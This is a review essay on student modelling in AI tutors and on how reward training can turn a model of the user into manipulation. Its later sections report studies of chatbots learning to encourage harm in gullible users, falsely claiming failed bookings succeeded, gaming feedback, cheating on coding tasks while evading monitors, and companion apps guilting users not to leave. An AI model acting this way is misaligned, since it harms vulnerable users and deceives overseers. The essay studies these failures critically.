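Some platforms look for misconceptions using multiple-choice questions whose wrong options each match a known error. Programs can then predict which wrong option a pupil will pick, but their accuracy often levels off at around 65–70%, according to Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*. One reason is that it is hard to tell from the chosen option whether the pupil was guessing or had made a slip. Mitton and colleagues therefore built a system that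 also uses the pupil's conversation with a tutor.

The system first uses a language model to read the question, the pupil's answer and the conversation, and to write a description of the likely misconception. A second program then searches a tutor-written list of misconceptions for the entries closest in meaning to this description. Finally, a language model ranks those entries from most to least likely. The researchers trained and tested the system on 922 real conversations covering 546 misconceptions, and none of the misconceptions used for testing appeared in training.

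In one conversation, a pupil had chosen 14 as the answer to 7². The human tutor's diagnosis was that he confused squaring with doubling, while the system's was that he multiplied the number by its exponent. Both explain the answer, since 7 × 2 is 14, but they predict different mistakes. A pupil who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21 for 7³, while one who only confuses squaring with doubling might get it right. The tutor did not ask a question that could distinguish the two, but explained that squaring means multiplying 7 by itself. The pupil then answered 49, and the conversation ended. Nothing in it showed how he had arrived at 14, so the "correct" diagnosis was partly a guess.

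When given the whole list of misconceptions and asked for the ten likeliest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, was worse than simple keyword matching at putting the right one near the top. It did much better as part of the three-step system, and a far smaller model with extra training did about as well. The researchers kept only conversations in which the human tutor had rated the misconception as at least 75% likely, so the test leaves out pupils whose errors puzzled the tutor, for whom a diagnosis would be most useful. The study also did not measure whether pupils learned more after a correct diagnosis.

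Other systems try to estimate feelings and motives. *OnlineMate* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of AI classmates and teachers that discuss a lesson with the student. After each remark, an AI character writes several guesses about the student's state of mind and labels each as a belief, desire, intention, emotion or thought. It also estimates how advanced the student's thinking is, on a scale from remembering facts to creating something new. It then revises the guesses to suit its own role and the lesson, picks the most plausible one, and replies.

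The revision step is questionable because it changes the system's guess about the student to fit the character the system is playing. When a student asks why a neural network has a certain component, an expert character may treat the question as a request for information, while a struggling classmate may treat it as a need for sympathy. If the first guess is that the student wants to play a game, a teacher character reinterprets this as an interest in practical applications. This keeps the lesson on course but discards a guess that may have been right. A bored student would get an answer about applications that doesn't address the boredom.

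Gao and colleagues tested OnlineMate on simulated students, whose feelings another language model had generated, so the results are weak evidence about real students. Estimating emotion also raises legal problems, since the European Union bans some forms of emotion recognition in schools. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that confusion and frustration may be more useful to a tutor than a mastery score, but they change faster and are harder to infer.

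### Choosing what to teach next

An estimate of what the student knows is useful only if it changes what the tutor does. A tutor can give a hint, explain a rule, show a similar example or ask for a step to be justified, and the best choice depends on why the student is stuck. Language models usually learn to write the reply people prefer at that moment, which is a poor guide to what will help over a whole lesson. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) instead condense the conversation into a short description of the student's state and train the tutor to choose actions for their longer-term effect.

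*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) trains a tutor to choose among six teaching strategies, including those above. At each point in a practice conversation, a language model writes one reply for each strategy. A simulated student then attempts the problem ten times after each reply. If one strategy leads to more correct answers than any other, its reply becomes a training example. To test whether the tutor needed information about the student, the researchers also trained versions that saw the problem and its solution but not the conversation. On one set of mathematics problems, the simulated students solved 72.7% with the full version and 50.6% with the restricted one. On science questions, the restricted version did slightly better, at 66.7% against 63.9%.

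Even where the conversation helped, it helped students solve the current problem, because the training rewarded that. Students solved 66.4% of the mathematics problems when the tutor always gave a worked example, but only 8.4% when it always gave a hint. A real student might learn more from struggling with a hint than from imitating the steps of an example, but this training method would not detect that extra learning.

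Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, to test whether language models reason about a learner at all when they decide what to teach. They used a task called Graph Teaching, which they had previously given to people. A student moves down a diagram of circles joined by lines and collects the points in each circle she visits. She knows only some of the lines and takes the best path she can find. The teacher sees the whole diagram and the path she took, but not which lines she knows. The teacher can show her one line and should pick the one that will most help her next attempt.

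In one example from the instructions, the student collects 2 points, then 1, then 1, for a total of 4. From her second-to-last circle, another line leads to a circle worth 3. She would have taken that line if she had known about it, so the teacher can conclude that she didn't know. Showing her this line raises her total to 6. A different line into the same circle would add one point, but only if she already knew the line leading to it.

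The Bayes-optimal teacher makes this reasoning exact by using inverse planning to work out from the student's path what she knows. It scores each line *x* by the gain it can expect from showing it:

*U*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*T* | path) × [*V*(*T* + *x*) − *V*(*T*)]

Here *T* is one possible set of lines the student knows, and *P*(*T* | path) is its probability given the path she took. *V*(*T*) is the most points she can collect with those lines, and *V*(*T* + *x*) is the most once she also knows *x*. The sum covers every possible *T*. In the example, the line she certainly doesn't know has an expected gain of 2 points. If every line is equally likely to be known or unknown beforehand, the expected gain from the alternative line is only about a third of a point.

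Harootonian and colleagues compared this teacher with seven simpler ones.

| Teacher | How it scores a line |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Expected gain, given that the student took the best path she knew |
| No inverse planning | Expected gain, given only that she knew the lines she used |
| Prior only | Expected gain, ignoring her path |
| Reward | Total points in the two circles the line joins |
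| Depth | How far down the diagram it lies |
| Reward and depth | A weighted mixture of the two |
| Best route | Most points she could collect by taking it |
| Average route | Average points over all complete paths that use it |

The reward rule often gives good advice. In the example, it picks the same line as the Bayes-optimal teacher. But suppose the student had already used that line, reaching it through a circle worth 1 point when she could have gone through one worth 2. The reward rule would still recommend the line, although she has just shown that she knows it.

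The researchers ran 12 language models, the newest from 2025, dozens of times each on 40 diagrams, then worked out which of the eight teachers best predicted each run's choices. For most models it was the Bayes-optimal teacher, and these models gave advice that was close to the best possible. People had been more divided, with one group reasoning about the student and another relying on simple rules. A few models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed a similar mixture.

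Harootonian and colleagues then gave the language models two exercises that had changed how people taught. Before teaching, the models had to mark either three lines that the student probably didn't know or three lines attached to the most valuable circles. Marking unknown lines had improved people's teaching, even after the exercise stopped. The models marked sensible lines but did not reliably teach better afterwards, and marking lines attached to valuable circles made several of them teach worse. A developer who adds "first consider what the student doesn't know" to a tutor's instructions may therefore get a sensible list but no better teaching. Saxena and colleagues found a similar gap with their short stories.

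The Bayes-optimal teacher fits the models well, but Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have learned a complicated shortcut that gives the same answers without inferring what the student knows. The task also removes the hardest part of understanding a pupil, because the instructions state that the student took the best path she knew. The models did not have to consider carelessness, boredom or a wish to finish early. In ordinary tutoring, language models seem to adapt less. Adak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Conrad Borchers and Tianze Shou in which changing the information about a student's errors and skills had only a limited effect on the models' teaching.

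### An audit of 88 studies

Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of language-model tutors and found that only 20 contained an explicit estimate of the student's knowledge, misconceptions, goals or feelings. Fourteen of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next. By contrast, 62 of the 88 studies had an explicit teaching policy, such as asking guiding questions or withholding answers. Only nine studies had an estimate of the student, an action based on it, a teaching policy, and a measured effect on the student or the task.

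The audit also placed each study on a five-step "evidence ladder", according to the strongest claim about students that it could support.

| Level | Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One part of the system, or a single reply, works as intended | 12 |
| 2 | The teaching is of good quality, usually according to raters | 49 |
| 3 | The student's later behaviour or success on the task changes | 17 |
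| 4 | Real students learn more, as measured by a test | 9 |
| 5 | The learning lasts, or carries over to new material | 1 |

A study at a low level is not necessarily bad. Someone who builds a better test of tutors, for instance, may not intend to show that students learn. The levels also do not measure how well researchers carried out a study, so a careful experiment at level 2 may be more reliable than a poor trial at level 4. The problem is that too few studies are at the top, particularly among those that model the student. Of the nine studies with the whole chain, five are at level 2, three at level 3, and one, by Chung and colleagues, at level 4.

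Two systems show the limits of level-2 results. *RegulaTutor* (2026) reports that the system's teaching score fell from 3.34 to 3.20 when its teaching policy could no longer adapt to the student. *DeepTutor* (2026) reports that removing the stored profile of the learner lowered ratings for personalisation more than ratings for accuracy. A tutor without a profile of the student will naturally seem less personal, but neither comparison measured whether the student learns less.

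### Trials with real students

Tutors can teach well without an explicit model of the student. In 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class, where students work on problems together. Adak and colleagues classify this tutor as having a deliberate teaching strategy but no explicit estimate of the student's knowledge. An earlier experiment, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), tested help written by ChatGPT, without any conversation. Among 274 participants working on mathematics problems, those who received this help gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none.

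*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI tutors with human tutors. Its 2,383 participants took practice tests for the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam, before and after an hour spent with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. On average, their students gained 0.58 points less than the human tutors' students. The 90% confidence interval ran from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more, well within the 4.09-point limit the researchers had set for equivalence. They could not establish equivalence for the verbal section on its own.

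Every tutor in StudentBench, human or AI, received a list of the student's mistakes on the first test. The trial therefore shows that AI tutors can teach with this information, but not how much it helped. Participants took the second test immediately after tutoring, so the results do not show how much they remembered a month later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial in five British secondary schools that tested pupils on later topics. The 165 pupils chatted about mathematics with either human tutors or LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching. Pupils supported by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. The researchers describe the trial as exploratory, and it did not separate the effect of LearnLM's understanding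 of the pupil from that of its other strengths, such as asking good questions.

In ordinary schools, a chatbot may have little effect because pupils hardly talk to it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every pupil tried it, but they used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and many were one or two words long. A one-word message gives the tutor almost no evidence of what the pupil has misunderstood. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, compared with about 0.10 for Khan Academy's exercises without the chatbot at the same level of use, and about 0.32 for human tutoring.

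### After the help is gone

A student who gets more answers right with a chatbot may be learning more, or may be letting the chatbot do the work. Testing her without the chatbot shows which. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in a field experiment in high-school mathematics, published in 2025. Some students practised with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and others with a textbook and their notes.

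*An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recounts that unrestricted access to the chatbot improved students' work during practice but lowered their scores once they had to work alone. The version with hints largely avoided this harm, but Asher and colleagues note that its users learned no more than the students with textbooks.

Access to a general chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students given access to AI scored higher on a later test without it, and a smaller advantage remained after a week. The advantage lasted among those who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them. But the experiment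 randomised access to AI, not how students used it, so those who chose to use it as a tutor may already have been keener to learn.

Both experiments measured learning on a timed task or over a short course of practice, and in both the students knew the AI was there to help. The difference in results may come from what the chatbot replaced. In mathematics practice, students learn mostly by working out the answers, so a chatbot that supplies the answers takes away the practice. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which may have helped them learn the topic.

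*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of data from the mathematics platform ALEKS, warns that copying answers from AI can also distort a tutor's estimate of what a student knows. In the earlier example, a student whose estimate started at 0.4 would reach 0.95 after copying two correct answers from a chatbot, and would move on without having learned anything. The program sets the chance that a student who lacks the skill guesses correctly at 20%, but with a chatbot she is right nearly every time. Her answers are no longer evidence of mastery, so the estimate should stay at 0.4. It is uncertain how often this happens on ALEKS, because the researchers had to infer AI use from patterns in the data.

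### With and without the learner model

Asher and colleagues came close to comparing the same tutor with and without a learner model, though only for the diagnosis of a single mistake. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a simple fencing problem, and gave them three more to practise on. In one, a yard has 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback:

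- the correct answer alone
- the answer with a general explanation
- the same explanation with a few sentences from a language model about the participant's own mistake
- a conversation in which the model asked guiding questions until the participant found the answer or ran out of turns

On the final test, participants who received an explanation of their own mistake as well as a general explanation did not score significantly better than those who received only the general one. Neither group reliably outscored participants who were shown only the correct answer, although participants rated feedback with explanations as more helpful. Students' ratings of a tutor's helpfulness may therefore be a poor guide to how much it teaches them. Diagnosing mistakes could still be useful, because the general explanation may already have covered the participant's mistake.

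On harder versions of the problems they had practised, participants who received guiding questions scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those who received explanations, although the researchers had predicted no benefit. In one conversation, a participant had left a whole side of the yard out of an equation to make room for the gate. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation. Participants who received guiding questions reached the right answer in this way after 64% of their mistakes, and they found the session less frustrating than the others did.

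It is unclear how much of this benefit came from understanding the participant. The conversations averaged 13.3 minutes, versus about 7 for the explanations, and gave people several more attempts at each problem. A fixed list of guiding questions might have worked as well. The effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and did not extend to problems that required a different skill or a combination of skills.

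Chung and colleagues ran a longer and larger test, in which the learner model chose the exercises. In 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. All had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers to students who had not made a serious effort. An algorithm picked the difficulty of each practice problem for a randomly chosen half of the students, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

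The algorithm describes each student by three numbers: how well she performs at the start of a topic, how well she could perform after solving every problem, and how fast she improves. It keeps many possible combinations of these numbers, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every problem. Its evidence is a language model's count of her serious attempts and rating of her conversations with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does is a better sign than asking for the answer. Correcting a program's logic counts as a serious attempt, but changing its spacing does not. This avoids the weakness of Bayesian knowledge tracing, in which a typing error looks like a failure to understand. The algorithm then simulates many sequences of future problems, finds the one that should lead to the best performance, and gives her the first problem in it.

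At the end of the course, students took a written exam without digital devices. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Chung and colleagues cite an estimate that would make this equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, but such conversions vary widely between countries and subjects. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

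This is the best evidence that modelling students improves teaching, because both groups had the same chatbot and took the exam without it. The reason for the gain is less clear. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence seem to have gained mainly by spending more time on them and making more attempts. Problems of the right difficulty may have kept them interested. If so, the learner model would have helped more by keeping students working than by correcting their misunderstandings.

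The adaptive group also received harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone does not explain the gain, but their pilot study analysed only 28 students. A stricter trial, like the one suggested for therapy chatbots, would give each student in the control group the sequence that the algorithm had chosen for another student, so that both groups got the same mixture of easy and hard problems. Another trial could replace the three-number model with a simple rule, such as setting a harder problem after each quick success. If students did just as well with the rule, the tutor would not need to analyse their conversations.

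## When does training turn a model of the user into a means of manipulation?

The adaptive tutor in the Taipei trial used its estimate of each student to choose the problem that should most improve her programming. A chatbot can use the same kind of estimate to choose the reply that the user will rate highest. Helping the user and earning a high rating usually call for the same reply, because people tend to like replies that help them. The two aims conflict when someone would rate a harmful reply above an honest one. If training rewards high ratings, a system that can recognise such people earns more reward by giving them harmful replies while still helping everyone else.

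### What counts as manipulation

Therapists and teachers also change what people believe, want and feel, so influence alone can't be the test of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that definitions of manipulation differ over whether the influencer must have an incentive, intend the influence, hide it or cause harm.

Many definitions of manipulation require the influence to be hidden. Daniel Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that covertly steer users towards a hidden objective. On this view, cognitive behavioural therapy is not manipulation, because the patient knows the therapist will question her beliefs and has agreed to it. But some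 manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging and emotional blackmail as examples of manipulation, such as when a friend makes it clear that he will sulk unless he gets his way.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator regards as mistaken. A therapist who questions a patient's belief that she is unlovable is not manipulating her, because he thinks the belief is false. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but argues that it also fails. Noggle's account is hard to apply to a chatbot because it depends on what the manipulator thinks.

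In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind look instead at how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers people facts and arguments they can examine, as a good maths teacher does. Manipulation deliberately bypasses their reasoning, and Akbulut and colleagues count this as a harm even if it fails to change anyone's mind. Therapy is harder to classify, because a therapist's warmth can also change minds without any argument. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which persuade people without telling them anything new but do not seem clearly manipulative.

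Zachary Kenton and colleagues define manipulation without reference to intent, using effects such as bypassed deliberation or a faulty state of mind. Good therapy should leave a patient better able to deliberate, but Kenton's team concedes that the definition might cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions. Marcia Baron argues that even a human manipulator need not intend to manipulate, and that it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. Training for high ratings fits this description rather well, because it rewards the result regardless of how the system got it. The most practical test for a chatbot is therefore whether it exploits a weakness or false belief instead of giving good reasons. Researchers can apply this test to a conversation without deciding what the chatbot intended.

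### The incentive to influence feedback

A rating depends on both the reply and the person who gives it. A chatbot can therefore earn better ratings by writing more useful replies or by changing the person, for instance by making her more dependent on its approval. Carroll and colleagues describe such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects:

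reply → user's state of mind → rating → reward

A system has an incentive to influence anything through which its actions affect its reward, which here includes the user's state of mind. It may never act on this incentive if no reply that exploits it comes up during training. A language model can also manipulate people without this incentive, by imitating manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

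The same diagram describes good teaching. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. Teaching differs from manipulation in what the system is rewarded for. A student who has learned nothing will probably do badly in an exam without the tutor, but she may still rate the tutor highly.

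The result also depends on whether the system is trained to maximize its rating in one conversation or its total over many. Suppose an honest reply earns a rating of 0.6 in every conversation. A second reply, which undermines the user's confidence, earns only 0.4 today, but she then rates the next nine conversations 0.8 because she relies on the chatbot. A system trained only on today's rating will be honest. Over ten conversations, however, honesty earns 6.0 and undermining her confidence earns 7.6, so training on the total favors the second reply.

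### How accurate the targeting must be

Many users already have weaknesses that a chatbot could exploit without changing the users first. The difficulty is identifying these users. Suppose that everyone rates an honest reply 0.6, while a vulnerable 2% of users rate a flattering but harmful reply 0.9 and the rest rate it 0.3.

| Who gets the flattering reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.312 |
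| Nobody | 0.600 |
| 90% of vulnerable users and 5% of others | 0.591 |
| 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of others | 0.602 |
| All vulnerable users and nobody else | 0.606 |

Flattering a vulnerable user raises reward by 0.3, and flattering anyone else lowers it by 0.3. The others outnumber vulnerable users by 49 to 1, so flattering the users it flags as vulnerable increases the system's total reward only if it flags vulnerable users at more than 49 times the rate at which it flags others. Honesty therefore earns more reward than manipulation unless the system's model of the user is accurate enough to pass that threshold. The threshold falls to 9 if vulnerable users make up 10% of users, and to 1 if they make up half.

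Perfect targeting raises the average rating by just 0.006, so a developer who watched only the average would hardly notice it. It is unclear whether real systems can reach the necessary accuracy. *Rushes* (2026) presents a dataset of the choices users made in unfolding stories and reports that leading language models still predict those choices poorly. But a chatbot doesn't need to predict everything about a person, because a message such as "please just tell me it's fine" already shows which reply the user would prefer.

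### Training on simulated therapy conversations

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training alone would produce this kind of targeting. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. For the therapy setting, another language model generated thousands of users with problems such as drinking, gambling, theft and violence. Each user had a background, a list of character traits and a message asking for help.

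The chatbot wrote one reply to each message, and a language model playing the user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. Training then made the chatbot more likely to write replies like those in the top group and less likely to write replies like those in the bottom group. The new version of the chatbot talked to more users, and the cycle repeated.

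At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could get positive feedback. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage what it had discouraged before training. One user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

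The researchers then mixed gameable users, whose profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, with users whose profiles implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The training method may help to explain why so few users had so much influence. A batch of 160 conversations would include about three with gameable users, and if those three scored highest, they would supply three of the ten examples marked as good.

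Since the word "gullible" might have made gameable users too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, now with half of the users gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the chatbot learned to target gameable users faster than it had with the original profiles. This suggests that it needed only a cue that correlated with high ratings for harmful replies, not an understanding of vulnerability. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, so that the chatbot could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. That ratio of 3.75 would make targeting worthwhile in the illustration if half of users were vulnerable, but not if only 2% were.

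### Remedies and tests that failed

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from ordinary safety training into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned from the remaining borderline replies to encourage harm. In another setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users disliked hearing about the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded when it was trained without the filter, but with the filter it stopped lying and instead learned to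 talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. This is unsurprising, because the tests lacked the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Extra safety training improved some scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy setting, so a developer relying on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

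Williams and colleagues also asked the trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the user's profile. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it does not prove an intention to manipulate.

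The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice. The users and their ratings were simulated, and the clearest cues were written into the profiles. Real people may hide their weaknesses, and many would object to being told to steal. The models were also small by current standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned the same kinds of behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to test whether using more turns makes manipulation worse.

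### Which models learn to exploit users?

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the experiment with 11 models in three of the original settings, this time with half the users gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models learned to exploit gameable users less (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Larger models exploited them more in the other two settings, one where users asked a general chatbot for advice about something harmful and one where they asked for its political views (correlations of 0.81 and 0.72).

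To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only when the researchers also described gameable users as vulnerable and removed differences in how users wrote. Larger models seem better at responding cautiously to a stated vulnerability, but also better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs that someone wants approval. Such signs are probably more common in ordinary conversation than explicit warnings.

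Safety training offered some protection. Two mid-sized models without it exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chatbots did. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute part of this protection to their training method, which compares several replies to the same message and so has few harmful replies to reward if the model hardly ever writes them. The rewards did not make harm inevitable, because a chatbot could also raise its ratings in the therapy and advice settings by asking the user questions.

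It was hard to predict which models would go wrong. Before training, three models from one family showed no difference in how they treated the two kinds of user, but after training, one of them became worse than the smaller models in the family. The researchers consider only one of seven standard safety tests, the one for sycophancy, a useful predictor, and only when the chatbot had to infer what the user wanted to hear. These results come from short training runs on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may not hold for today's largest models.

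*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also found motivated reasoning in models that were trained to follow written rules and then rewarded for breaking them. Models that learned to answer harmful requests argued in their written reasoning that the rules did not apply. When models learned to cheat on coding tasks, however, monitors caught fewer cheats from them than from a model without the rules. Outside the rewarded behaviour, the models kept much of their original character. This fits the finding that a chatbot can manipulate one group and still behave well with everyone else.

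### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

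OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the tests in the simulations. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before launch appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the other signals were positive. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

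The episode shows that such training can contribute to harmful behaviour in a widely used product. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Nor is the episode evidence that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable people. In the illustration, flattering everyone lowers the average rating, but users in the ChatGPT trial seem to have responded well to a general shift towards flattery. A system may therefore not need to identify a vulnerable minority if most people reward some flattery in the short term.

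Meta ran a more controlled test. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart (a "Love" reaction). They used the predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety, and compared the resulting chatbots on real users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be emotionally exposed.

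This chatbot also learned to say goodbye too often. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes repeated the word turn after turn. This is a crude trick rather than manipulation based on a user's state of mind. Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

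*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of a video recommender, takes a more favourable view of user feedback. It argues that a system is less likely to game its reward when the reward comes from real feedback rather than from a model that predicts it. This is compatible with Meta's experience, because real feedback removes the prediction errors a system could exploit, but people may still react well to something that is bad for them.

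### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Unlike Meta's chatbot, some companion apps try to stop the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, in 1,200 conversations with six popular apps. Five of the apps responded to the goodbye with emotional pressure 37.4% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Their tactics included guilt, hints that the user would miss something and role-played physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, never did this in 200 conversations, so a companion app can work without such tactics.

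The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the friendly farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics also kept people talking, but for less time.

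The promise of one more thing made participants curious enough to stay, and pushier replies made some of them angry enough to answer back, but they did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, three-quarters included a statement that they still wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would have counted those statements as engagement.

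Companies may have little commercial reason to give up the most effective tactic, hinting at one more thing. In a further experiment, guilt-inducing or coercive replies made people more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it, but the hint did not significantly increase either inclination.

These findings are stronger evidence of manipulation than of a sophisticated user model. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps had little personal information about the user. In the experiment, everyone in a group received the same sentence. The chatbot only had to detect that the user was leaving. The study measured minutes in a single session, so it doesn't show what months of such pressure would do to someone who is lonely or ill.

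### Design, misuse and learned behaviour

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the companies wrote these tactics into their apps or whether the tactics emerged in training. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives their makers a motive to keep people talking but does not show that anyone designed the behaviour. A developer may be able to find deliberate tactics in the chatbot's instructions, but would need to compare versions from before and after training to find learned ones, which may not appear in any instruction.

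Misuse by third parties is a separate problem, since a fraudster might tell an otherwise well-behaved chatbot to win someone's trust and then ask for money. Akbulut and colleagues tested how Gemini 3 Pro behaves under instructions like these, in experiments with 10,101 people. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. It could manipulate when told to, though using more manipulative tactics did not consistently make it more persuasive. A model that passed such a test could still learn to manipulate if its developer later trained it on users' ratings.

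The causes can also overlap. Williams and colleagues point out that malicious users could train a chatbot to give harmful replies by rewarding them. Carroll and colleagues describe how a company might build a manipulative system without planning to, by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the versions that make the most money. They hold designers responsible for safety even when nobody intended the harm. An outside auditor can record what a chatbot says as a user leaves, but usually only the developer has the instructions, training data and earlier versions that would explain why it says it.

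## Does knowing a person's mind make a system more persuasive?

Much of the worry about user models assumes that the more a system knows about people, the more it can influence them. Experiments on persuasion can test this assumption, but many of them mix three abilities: persuasive skill, tailoring and belief tracking. A chatbot encouraging a patient to keep taking her blood pressure tablets uses persuasive skill when it presents clear facts that would impress almost anyone. It uses tailoring when it mentions that she works nights and has two children. It uses belief tracking when it works out from her replies that she is afraid of needing tablets for life, answers that fear, and notices whether the answer has reassured her. Belief tracking requires theory of mind, whereas tailoring can work from a list of facts and persuasive skill requires no knowledge of the patient.

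### Debates with personal data

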